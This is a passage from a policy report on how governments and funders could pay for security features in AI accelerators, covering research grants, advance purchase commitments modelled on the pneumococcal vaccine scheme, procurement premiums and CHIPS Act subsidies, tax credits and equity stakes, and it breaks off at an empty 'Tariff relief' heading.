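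Arm used the funding to build Morello, a fast 7-nanometre processor based on its Neoverse N1 design (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019). Those running the programme hoped that Arm would then add CHERI to the standard designs it licenses to other firms, and that a major operating system such as Android or iOS would support it. By 2025 UKRI considered this unlikely in the medium term. Too much existing software would need changes, Arm's engineers had other work to do, and CHERI had to compete for space on the chip with features customers had requested.

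According to the evaluation, programs also needed changes to less than 0.1 per cent of their code. In an operating system with 50 million lines, 0.1 per cent is still 50,000 lines, and developers have to find and test them all. Arm had put about £100 million of its own into a working prototype but still didn't put CHERI into a product. More research money would probably not have changed that decision.

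RSM had no comparison group and relied heavily on interviews with people who ran the programme or received its money. Its praise for the programme is therefore less convincing than its account of why the main plan failed, which the interviewees had little reason to invent.

CHERI has since made more progress in microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and door locks. A microcontroller's maker often controls all the software on it, so it doesn't have to wait for Apple or Google. Microsoft shrank CHERI to fit these chips and published a processor core that anyone could use. The start-up SCI Semiconductor built that core into a chip called ICENI. The first batch had come back from the factory by March 2026, according to CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by one of SCI's founders. SCI had planned to start mass production in 2026, about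 16 years after DARPA began paying for the research.

This smaller version may be more useful for AI accelerators than Morello. Nvidia's GPUs already contain small controllers that run Nvidia's own firmware, and a controller with CHERI could block many of the firmware flaws that AI models are getting better at finding. Nvidia could add one without asking customers to change their software. CHERI wouldn't stop an owner from opening the chip, though, because it protects against faulty software rather than physical attacks.

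### Money aimed at AI chips

Much less money has gone to features designed for AI chips. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study of flexHEG, which is a proposal to put an AI chip and a separate security processor inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. A break-in would erase the processor's keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The whole design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for back doors.

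Petrie and colleagues expected flexHEGs to reach the market because of US export controls and AI companies' wish to protect their models. They pointed to a January 2025 US rule that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres, but the Commerce Department dropped it four months later. AI companies still want to protect their models, but that doesn't give them a reason to buy a processor that enforces rules on their own work.

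ARIA has a programme of nearly £50 million called Scaling Trust, but its main purpose is to help AI agents deal with one another securely. Research that links digital security to the physical world is only one of its strands, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. Applicants can receive up to £3 million for projects of up to 18 months and don't have to contribute their own money, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust*. These terms suit a university or a start-up, but the grant wouldn't pay for a new accelerator.

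Philanthropists have funded flexHEGs more directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund recommended $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil, $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design, $461,000 for the start-up TamperSec, and most of the rest for American universities. Amodo is also helping ARIA build a testing ground for AI agents, due to open in early 2027.

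In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered another $2 million to $10 million. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* favoured firmware and enclosures that could be fitted to existing chips, because new silicon would take too long. It sought a working system that uses timed signals to verify location. An early prototype already existed, but it had to trust the server's CPU, which the owner controls. Longview suggested having the Nvidia GPU itself sign the replies, but an outside team would probably need Nvidia to sign the new firmware.

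Even if Longview awarded the full $10 million, the two rounds would total $14.1 million, about 7 per cent of the engineering cost in the reference case. That is enough to build enclosures, test protocols and pay people to attack them. A government could use the results to decide which features deserve a much larger grant.

### What happened to the American research bodies

Advocates of on-chip security have proposed the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a planned public-private consortium with its own research facilities, as a funder. The U.S. Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to a nonprofit called Natcast to run the center, and Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions. In its *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025), the department then declared that Natcast had been set up illegally and that their agreement was void. Natcast laid off its staff and closed the next month.

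The department recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone on costs such as leases, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. In April 2026 the department published a new charter, under which it will run the centre itself. The department still had no detailed plan, and in May officials said they hadn't yet spoken to the Defense Department, which is supposed to be a member. The auditors estimate that the department lost at least two years of planning because of the change.

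The department has meanwhile begun to invest in individual companies, which *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) calls a "venture-capital approach". The department has made final awards of $150 million to xLight for a light source used in chipmaking, $500 million to SandboxAQ for AI research into new materials, and $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that work in harsh environments. All three companies are giving the government shares in return. None of the awards is for security features in AI chips.

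A good proposal might still get money from this fund. One of the four technical areas the law gives the centre is measurement for "security and supply chain verification", which could include better ways to find a circuit that a spy has added. NIST has also continued 64 research projects of its own, including one on 3D images of structures beneath a chip's surface. Funding is less certain for packaging research, which tamper-evident seals would need. The department had awarded $100 million to each of three packaging projects, but by July 2026 it had cancelled one and was still deciding what to do with the other two.

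The Microelectronics Commons is still funding projects. The Defense Department set it up with $2 billion for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 to help turn laboratory designs into chips, and its eight regional hubs work on areas including AI hardware and secure computing, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. DoD funds eight Microelectronics Commons hubs*. In April 2026 the program awarded more than $200 million to 26 projects through an other transaction, according to NSTXL's *Microelectronics Commons Project Year 2 Awards Announced* (2026). The awards average about $8 million each, which is enough for a test chip with a new root of trust but far too little for an accelerator. An agency that wanted to use the hubs would have to act soon, because they are preparing to support themselves after fiscal 2028.

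### What a grant leaves unpaid

If a government grant covered the full $200 million of engineering for the large firm in the reference case, the firm would still lose $110 million by shipping the feature. Lost sales and extra parts would cost it $210 million, and its private benefit would be $100 million. The firm could sensibly accept the grant, finish the design and leave the feature out of the product.

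The grant would be enough only if the feature put off fewer than about 0.4 per cent of customers; the reference case has 1 per cent. A stronger root of trust might meet that condition, because customers would hardly notice it, but location verification could easily put off more. If the feature also delayed the chip by a month, the remaining shortfall could reach $860 million.

A grant helps a small firm much more. The rival that sells 100,000 chips has a shortfall of $211 million, almost all of it engineering costs, so the same $200 million would leave only $11 million uncovered. But the government would pay $2,000 for each protected chip, compared with $200 at the large firm.

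An agency can write the grant so that a finished design doesn't go unused. For example, the recipient might have to license the design to other firms at a fair price if it hasn't shipped the feature within three years. Nvidia could refuse those terms, since it doesn't need the money, but a smaller firm might accept them. To get the feature into the recipient's own products, the government would have to cover the remaining loss another way, such as by promising to buy the finished chips.

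### The case for an open design

A prototype can be worth paying for even if the firm that built it never sells it. If the design is public, other firms can copy it, and a government needs to pay for the hardest engineering only once. Suppose a government spent $200 million on an open design that cut each firm's engineering cost from $200 million to $80 million. Five firms would save $600 million in total, three times what the government spent.

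The large firm in the reference case would still have a shortfall of $190 million, so an open design alone wouldn't persuade it. But the design might also save time, because circuits that other people have already built and attacked are less likely to need a late repair. At $25 million in gross profit a day, avoiding a week's delay could be worth up to $175 million.

Some evidence suggests that firms reuse open security designs. Google has produced a chip based on OpenTitan, an open root of trust. The nonprofit lowRISC then reused many of OpenTitan's parts in a design for microcontrollers with CHERI, and SCI based ICENI on that design. In a statement published by Design & Reuse, Microsoft said it was pleased to see another company use its open core, and that this was one of the main reasons it had released the core.

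However, these successes are all small chips. SCI planned to make ICENI on a 22-nanometre process, and a firm that wanted the same circuits in a 2-nanometre accelerator would have to lay them out and test them again. Reusing circuits doesn't guarantee a quick release either. lowRISC expected ICENI to be on sale in the second half of 2025, but SCI was still showing the first batch on a development board in March 2026.

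Chip firms will also share the cost of some designs without a government's help. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, because they and their customers all needed one. Public money would add more if it funded parts that few customers ask for, such as tamper-evident packages and location protocols. It would also have to pay for upkeep, because a chip firm won't risk a $30 billion product on a security design that nobody is paid to repair. One participant in the British programme told RSM that others struggled to use some of the programme's software because its developers had too little money to keep it stable and offer support.

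## Government purchasing and advance purchase commitments

Unlike a research grant, buying accelerators lets a government reward a finished product. The government can refuse to buy chips without a feature, or pay a premium for chips that have it. Before a product exists, it can also sign an advance purchase commitment, a binding promise to buy the product if it meets a specification. A refusal or a premium works best for features that are nearly ready, because few firms would spend $200 million in the hope that an agency will still want the result in four years.

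### The Pentagon's security chip

In July 2007 the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered that all new department computers include a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) where available. A TPM is a small chip that stores a computer's cryptographic keys and helps show whether anyone has altered its startup software. Anyone who bought a computer without one had to justify it in writing, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007).

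PC makers were installing TPMs well before the Department of Defense required them. IBM introduced the chips in business computers in 1999, and by August 2005 Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Lenovo and others were selling machines with them (Spooner, *Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches*, 2005). The research firm IDC then forecast growth from about 20 million units in 2005 to more than 250 million in 2010. When the Army made TPMs compulsory in 2006, IDC already expected 80 per cent of laptops to have one by 2009, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). A month after the department-wide order, Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) described TPMs as built into virtually all computers shipped to companies and governments. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), the Department of Defense gave the chips' wide availability as a reason for requiring them.

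The timing suggests the order had little effect on whether PC makers installed TPMs. It may have helped keep TPMs in cheaper models, but none of these accounts separates the order's effect from the existing trend.

Most owners didn't use the chips. In about 2011 the chief executive of Wave Systems, which sold TPM software, said that only 1 to 2 per cent were in use, according to Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*. His company stood to gain if more customers switched theirs on, so there is reason for some caution about the figure. The Pentagon's rule didn't address the problem. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) still advised defence organisations that they could comply by buying suitable machines, even if they weren't using the TPMs.

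Microsoft had more influence over consumer PCs. From 28 July 2016, it required new Windows computer models to include a TPM 2.0 and have it switched on, according to its *TPM recommendations*. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* notes that TPMs had until then been common in business machines but less so in consumer ones. Microsoft enforced the rule through its hardware certification programme, which PC makers could hardly ignore. It later announced a similar rule for servers and told customers they would get the protection without changing their tender documents. The NSA also credits operating-system vendors with helping spread TPMs.

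For accelerators, Nvidia's software is the closest equivalent to Windows, but Nvidia is one of the firms the government needs to persuade. The large cloud companies are the next best candidates because they buy so many chips. An agency that sets its own requirement should avoid the Pentagon's mistake by paying only when installed chips send valid attestation reports, which would show that the feature is working.

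### How much the government buys

The US government probably accounts for only a few per cent of demand for AI chips. This is a rough estimate based on recent announcements, because there is no complete public count. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two supercomputers, one with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and one with 10,000. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is working with Nvidia to deploy 2 million GPUs and to build federal "AI factories" with 100,000.

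These projects add up to 210,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If each of the government's GPUs does the work of two or three H100s, they make up about 3 or 4 per cent of that total. Their share will be smaller by the time they are all running, because companies keep buying more chips.

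Spending figures give a similar result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the spy agencies, though Congress still had to agree. Adding $30,000 for each of the 210,000 GPUs brings the total to $15.3 billion, or about 3 per cent of Nvidia's yearly revenue at its latest rate. This total probably counts some chips twice, because the agencies run most of their classified models on AWS, and some of the $9 billion would go on power and cooling. It also leaves out smaller and secret purchases. A reasonable guess for the government's share is 2 to 5 per cent.

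*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance much higher, at just under 20 per cent. That figure covers more than the US government, so it is better read as an upper limit on the US government's share.

The government also gets much of its AI through service contracts. Professional and information services account for 98 per cent of federal AI contract spending, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). The contractor or its cloud provider often chooses the chips, so a rule that covered only hardware purchases would miss them. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of the contracts' potential value, so a clause in its contracts alone would cover nearly all of this market.

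Even then, few chips outside government might change. Classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones, so AWS could install special chips for the CIA without changing the rest of its fleet.

### What a premium would cost

In the reference case, the firm makes $18,000 in gross profit on each chip. Suppose the government normally buys 50,000 of the firm's 1 million chips and announces that it will now buy only chips with the feature. The firm could lose $900 million in gross profit, almost three times the $310 million shortfall. It should therefore add the feature even if the government pays nothing extra.

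But the threat works only if the firm can't sell those chips to someone else. In 2026 there was a global shortage of the best accelerators, and the Inquirer reported that the CIA and NSA couldn't run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Agencies in that position are unlikely to refuse chips, and Nvidia would have plenty of other customers if they did.

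A premium can work during a shortage because it makes the government's order more profitable than other orders. The table shows the premium that would close the $310 million shortfall.

| Chips that earn the premium | Share of the firm's sales | Premium per chip | Share of chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3% | $10,333 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 5% | $6,200 | 21% |
| 500,000 | 50% | $620 | 2% |

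The total is $310 million in every row, so a larger order saves the government money only if other buyers pay part of the premium. If the feature delayed the chip by a month, the premium could rise to $21,200 per chip on an order of 50,000. The National Academies found that even raising an order from 10,000 to 100,000 units leaves the Defense Department short of the scale that modern chip development requires.

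The contract also has to specify which chips must have the feature. If the firm could make a special version for the government, it would avoid losing other customers, and a premium of about $4,000 on each of 50,000 chips would cover the engineering and parts. A special version might be worth buying for stronger confidential computing, because spies want the models that agencies run. Location verification needs wider coverage, because smugglers are much more likely to get chips from a reseller in Malaysia than from a federal laboratory. The government should therefore pay the premium on the 50,000 chips it buys but require location verification in all 1 million.

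A government order has more influence on a smaller firm. The rival that sells 100,000 chips has a shortfall of $211 million. If it won an extra order for 50,000 chips by adding the feature, the $900 million in gross profit would more than cover that shortfall, and it would need no premium. The firm would have to find enough factory capacity, and agencies would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Still, an agency willing to adapt its software could get the feature built and give Nvidia a reason to match it.

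### How the vaccine commitment worked

A firm that develops a feature before agreeing on a price takes a risk, because once it has spent the $200 million, the government can press for a low price or make the feature compulsory and pay nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An advance purchase commitment addresses it by fixing the terms before the firm invests.

The best-known advance purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme began in 2009 under Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), written by three economists who helped design the scheme, describes its terms and results. The table compares its main terms with those of a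 possible commitment for accelerators.

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Accelerators (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Protection against strains common in developing countries | Location verification that passes published tests |
| Price | At most $3.50 a dose, plus a subsidy on early doses | Market price plus $6,200 a chip |
| Quantity | A promised number of doses each year | 50,000 chips, with the feature in every chip of that model |
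| Judge | An independent committee | A laboratory paid by the government |
| Expiry | Supply contracts end after ten years | Offer lapses if no chip passes by the end of 2030 |

Gavi divided the fund according to how much each firm promised to supply. The projected need was 200 million doses a year. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million a year, which entitled each of them to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a subsidy on their first doses. In return, they had to keep supplying the vaccine for years at the lower price (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*). A chip firm could similarly promise to keep the security feature in its next two generations of chips without another premium.

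Tying the money to promised supply avoided a flaw in simpler subsidies. With a fixed subsidy per dose and no supply commitment, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund over time. A chip firm could similarly draw out the fund by putting the security feature in only a few thousand chips a year, so payments should depend on the share of its chips that have the feature.

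By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine had reached nearly half of the children in the eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children had received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. This is encouraging, but a comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other causes.

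The vaccines were also in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The scheme is therefore better evidence that a commitment can spur mass production of a nearly finished product than that it can spur invention. Location verification is at a similar stage, since working software exists but needs hardening. A tamper-proof enclosure is further off and would probably need research grants as well as a commitment. Kremer and colleagues see commitments as a supplement to such grants.

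Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less. But they calculate that, under their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that firms would refuse. The same reasoning applies to chips if the public benefit is large. For a feature worth $5 billion to the public, cutting the firm's payment by $50 million would be a mistake if it raised the chance of refusal by much more than 1 percentage point.

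Vaccine buyers also had to contribute some of their own money, which gave them a reason to reject a product that met the specification but was no use to them. An accelerator fund could create the same incentive by paying only the premium and leaving agencies to pay the normal price from their own budgets. Agencies would then have little reason to buy a secure chip that was too slow.

### The CNAS proposal

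In January 2024, CNAS cited the success of vaccine commitments when it proposed a version for AI chips that would reward firms with market access rather than money. Under its "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would define a set of security features with help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. Firms that built these features into controlled chips would get better access to foreign markets. For example, Commerce might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to stop presuming that it will refuse licences for lower-risk customers in China.

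CNAS favoured this approach because it would use no public money and because export controls had already cost chip firms a lot of revenue. In the reference case, an extra 2 per cent of sales would bring the firm $360 million in gross profit, more than enough to cover the shortfall.

A promise about export policy is less reliable than a purchase contract. A firm can sue for damages if the government breaks a contract, but may have no remedy if the Commerce Department changes its export rules. The department dropped its January 2025 rule on foreign data centres after four months, far less time than it takes to design a chip. A firm could build the features and then find that the reward was gone, which is the problem an advance commitment is supposed to solve. CNAS (2024) kept export rewards in a later set of recommendations, but also called for direct research funding.

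#### Budget and legal authority

If the government wanted to pay in cash, the Defense Department or the Energy Department would be a better buyer than Commerce, because they use far more accelerators. Commerce has funded chip production for the military through Intel's Secure Enclave award, but the award paid for manufacturing rather than finished accelerators. Two Commerce agencies, NIST and BIS, could still write the specification.

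The buyer would need money or special permission from Congress. The Antideficiency Act generally stops officials from signing contracts before Congress has provided the funds, so an agency usually can't promise in 2027 to buy chips in 2030. Congress solved this problem for medicines in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for defences against biological and other weapons and let officials promise to buy products still in development. They agreed to pay the biotechnology company VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of an anthrax vaccine. When VaxGen missed a deadline in 2006, they cancelled the contract and didn't have to pay for the doses.

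The Defense Production Act could also provide authority. It lets the president commit to buying technology that is essential to national defence, although Congress has to keep renewing the act and funding purchases. The Defense Department used the act in a 2025 deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, that included a guaranteed minimum price for ten years. To use it for accelerators, officials would have to find that industry couldn't reasonably be expected to supply the security feature in time without help.

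#### Paying for what firms would do anyway

That finding would be hard to justify for ordinary confidential computing, which Nvidia already sells, or for basic location software, which it gives away. A 2005 commitment to buy computers with TPMs would also have wasted money. If a firm had an even chance of adding a feature without help, the government would spend an average of $620 million for each feature that would not otherwise have been added, twice the shortfall in the reference case.

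The government can reduce this risk by setting the specification above what firms have already announced. For location verification, it could pay only if the GPU itself signs the replies and its signing key survives a laboratory attack. It could also ask firms to bid the smallest premium they would accept, though Nvidia has little reason to bid low without a strong rival.

A purchase commitment can delay a security feature if firms hold the feature back while they wait for the offer. Officials should therefore avoid years of public discussion about a possible premium. Firms will also lobby for a specification that suits their own designs and excludes their rivals, as Kremer and colleagues warn about vaccines. An independent group should therefore write the specification before officials negotiate the price.

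### Pooling demand

The government would need other buyers to spread the cost over 500,000 chips. Allied governments could help, as they did with the vaccine fund, but their current supercomputers are small by comparison. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", with about 100,000 chips each, would make a bigger difference. Allies would first have to agree on one specification, and the National Academies report that even efforts to combine demand for the Defense Department's own chips have largely failed.

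Cloud and technology companies have far more buying power than governments. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figure includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, so it overstates what the five companies buy from Nvidia and AMD. Even so, two or three of them could probably provide more demand than all the allied governments together.

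AI labs would have to use their influence indirectly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. The labs could require a security feature in their next rental contracts, as the Pentagon could in its own. This would give cloud companies a reason to ask Nvidia for the feature.

These companies would be most likely to join a pool for features that protect models. If the buyers of 500,000 chips paid the $620 premium on each chip for stronger tamper resistance, a company buying 100,000 of them would pay $62 million, which could be worthwhile if it made a valuable model much harder to steal. The same company would gain little from proving its chips' location to BIS, so the government would have to pay for that feature itself or offer something in return.

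Cloud companies compete with one another, so joint negotiations over prices could break antitrust law. The government could more safely publish the specification and let each company decide separately whether to require it. A public promise from even one large customer would help, because the design firm could then expect to lose fewer sales.

### Data centres on federal land

The government can also set conditions for companies that build data centres on its land. In 2025 the Energy Department selected four sites for such projects, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal sites included security conditions, but President Trump revoked it that July and issued his own order to speed up permits.

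A lease could require every accelerator installed after a certain date to have the feature. The developer would then pay any premium in exchange for land and perhaps quicker access to power. But if the condition costs much more than those benefits are worth, the developer will build on private land. The date also has to leave enough time for chip design. If a lease signed in 2027 required tamper-proof packages in 2028, the developer would have no compliant chips to buy.

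Like the government's own purchases, these conditions are better suited to features that protect models than to features that catch smugglers. A company training a valuable model on federal land needs protection from foreign spies, and the government already controls the site. The government could require the developer to let independent testers attack the site's defences, including the chips, before training begins.

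## Subsidies, tax credits and equity stakes for chip factories

The US government has offered chip factories far more money than it spends on accelerators. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing grants and created a tax credit with no upper limit. Officials could ask for better security in return. But much of this money goes to companies that make chips that other firms design, and most of the security features governments want depend on the designer.

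### What a fab can add

A fab prints the circuits in its customer's design files, so if AMD leaves out a licence-checking circuit, a subsidy to TSMC will not add one. The fab and the packaging plant can still support security by making the chip exactly as designed, loading its cryptographic keys, sealing the package and keeping records of the parts.

The defence against a spy who wants to add a hidden circuit is to ensure that the fab makes the chip exactly as designed. A subsidised fab could restrict access to the design files, log every change to the masks and keep sample chips from each batch for independent laboratories to image. The design firm would not need to change its chip for any of these measures.

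If the factory generates each chip's secret key and writes it into the fuses, anyone who copies the factory's database of keys can impersonate every chip. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key pair and give the factory only the public half to certify. Even then, a dishonest employee could certify a few thousand extra keys for chips that don't exist. A smuggler could load those keys onto cheap computers in Kuala Lumpur, register the computers as newly bought accelerators and send the real accelerators to China. An auditor could catch this by comparing the number of certified keys with the number of working chips that left the plant.

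A packaging plant can apply a tamper-evident seal if the design firm has left room for it, but an enclosure that erases keys also needs a circuit inside the chip.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* proposes that importers register the Chinese chips in each product and that officials check the entries by taking apart random samples. If someone later found a flaw in one of those chips, the government could look up which products contained it. A similar register for accelerators could cover replaceable parts such as the power regulators on each board.

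### Who keeps the subsidy

A factory subsidy doesn't change the design firm's decision in the reference case. Suppose a foundry builds a $20 billion fab and gets a 35 per cent tax credit on all of it, worth $7 billion. The design firm still loses $310 million if it adds the feature.

The foundry might pass some of the money on to the design firm, which pays $12,000 to have each chip made. A 3 per cent price cut would save the firm $360 million on 1 million chips. But the firm would get that discount with or without the feature, so it would still save $310 million by leaving the feature out. The discount could change the firm's decision only if the foundry limited it to chips that have the feature. The Commerce Department could make this a condition of a foundry's grant, though paying the design firm directly would be simpler.

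Funding for chip factories is better suited to costs that arise in the factory. In the reference case, these costs are at most the $30 million for extra circuitry and parts, about a tenth of the shortfall. They would be a larger share for a tamper-evident package, because much of the new work is in assembly.

### Which conditions the government can attach

The government's power to add a security condition depends on the type of support.

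| Support | How to add a security condition | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grant | Contract | Existing awards can change only if the firm agrees |
| Factory tax credit | Act of Congress | The Treasury can only interpret conditions already in the law |
| Design tax credit | Act of Congress | The credit doesn't exist yet |
| Equity stake | Contract | Intel's deal is already signed |
| Tariff relief | Presidential proclamation, with detailed rules from Commerce | Chips for US data centres are already exempt |

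#### Grants

The Commerce Department negotiates each CHIPS Act grant with the applicant. It already considers a project's operational security and its approach to supply-chain risks, according to NIST's *National Security*. A new contract could add rules for handling keys or require independent inspection of sample chips.

Congress put tougher conditions in the act itself. For ten years, a company that takes a grant can't significantly expand its chip manufacturing in China or other "countries of concern", with limited exceptions. It also can't take part in certain joint research or technology licensing with companies from those countries. If it breaks these rules, Commerce can take back the entire award.

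Firms and their governments objected to the details of these conditions. South Korea asked Commerce to let recipients expand advanced plants in China by 10 per cent over the decade instead of 5. Commerce kept the 5 per cent limit in its final rule of September 2023, but dropped a proposal to treat any transaction of $100,000 or more as significant. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, which all have plants in China, still signed awards worth almost $12 billion in total in late 2024, which suggests that chip companies will accept a restrictive condition if the grant is large enough.

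Commerce relies on recipients to report planned expansions. A new fab would be hard to hide because it takes years to build and needs machines that only a few companies sell. Careless key handling is much harder to see from outside, so a security condition would need auditors in the plant. Commerce is also not publicly known to have reclaimed a grant over the China limits, so their enforcement is largely untested.

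Too many demands can drive an investor away. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has scrapped plans for two memory-chip plants in New York worth about $45 billion. The company had hoped to pay for them partly with revenue from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, but Washington hasn't granted the licences to ship more American equipment there. The obstacle was an export control rather than a grant condition, but a company deciding where to build has to consider both.

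#### Tax credits

The factory tax credit, Section 48D, began at 25 per cent of the cost of qualifying property. Congress raised it to 35 per cent for property that enters service after 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension, Expansion*. To qualify, a company must start construction by 31 December 2026, a deadline that the trade group SEMI says is too soon for projects that take years to plan. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill in November to extend the credit by five years, according to 박 (2026), *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls the credit a data-centre subsidy and wants Congress to let it expire.

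A company that meets the legal definition gets the credit without negotiating, so officials can't ask for anything extra. The law does limit expansion in China. A company that breaks this limit within ten years must repay the whole credit, unless it withdraws from the transaction within 45 days of the tax authorities notifying it, according to PwC's *Final regulations are issued on Section 48D credit*. The tax authorities coordinate with the Commerce and Defense departments to decide which transactions are significant, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer-friendly provisions*. They can't use that power to add a new test of how a factory handles keys.

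Congress could add such a test to the extension bill, preferably as a bonus. A fab that failed its security audit would then lose only the bonus, so the risk of failure would be less likely to deter investors. Congress took this approach in 2022, when it gave larger credits to clean energy projects that used enough American steel and parts. One extra percentage point on a $20 billion fab would be worth $200 million, which should easily pay for secure rooms, auditors and sample imaging.

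A tax credit for chip design would at least reach the firms that choose a chip's features. U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research Act of 2025* (2025), or STAR Act, would extend the Section 48D tax credit to design spending. The credit would cover 25 per cent of spending on design research, according to The Ripon Advance's *Moore, McCaul, Moolenaar offer bipartisan bill to provide semiconductor R&D tax credit*. Members of Congress introduced the bill in January 2025, and AIP's *Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action by December.

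In the reference case, a 25 per cent credit on $200 million of engineering would be worth $50 million and reduce the shortfall to $260 million. Congress would have much more influence if a firm had to include the feature to get any design credit. If all of Nvidia's $12.9 billion in research and development spending in fiscal 2025 had qualified, the credit would have been worth $3.2 billion, about ten times the reference case's shortfall.

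The credit would be expensive for taxpayers, though. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), which supports the bill, projects that private companies will invest $400 billion to $500 billion in chip design over ten years. A 25 per cent credit on all of that would cost $100 billion to $125 billion, mostly for work that firms would do anyway. A security condition is worth adding if Congress passes the credit for other reasons, but security features alone can't justify the credit.

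#### Equity stakes

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of Intel in return for $8.9 billion. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a military programme called Secure Enclave. According to Intel, the government gets no seat on the board and no special access to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. The deal also removed the government's right to reclaim an earlier grant of $2.2 billion. Amended terms kept a limit on Intel's expansion in certain countries but dropped its project milestones.

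The government's stake in Intel could make money for taxpayers, but it gives them almost no say over the company's products. A security term in the contract, such as a requirement to restore the memory checks Intel had dropped for speed, might have been more useful. Intel designs many of the CPUs that run alongside accelerators, so those checks could have helped protect AI models on other firms' GPUs.

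Commerce seems to have had the bargaining power to ask Intel for security features. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of a call in which a department lawyer warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A shareholder sued Intel's directors and the department in April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026), and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. A ruling against the department could make similar deals harder.

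The department has continued to seek shares in chip companies. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in return for minority stakes (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Up to $300 million would go to GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for the Pentagon. The letters precede final contracts, so officials still have time to add security terms.

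#### Tariff relief

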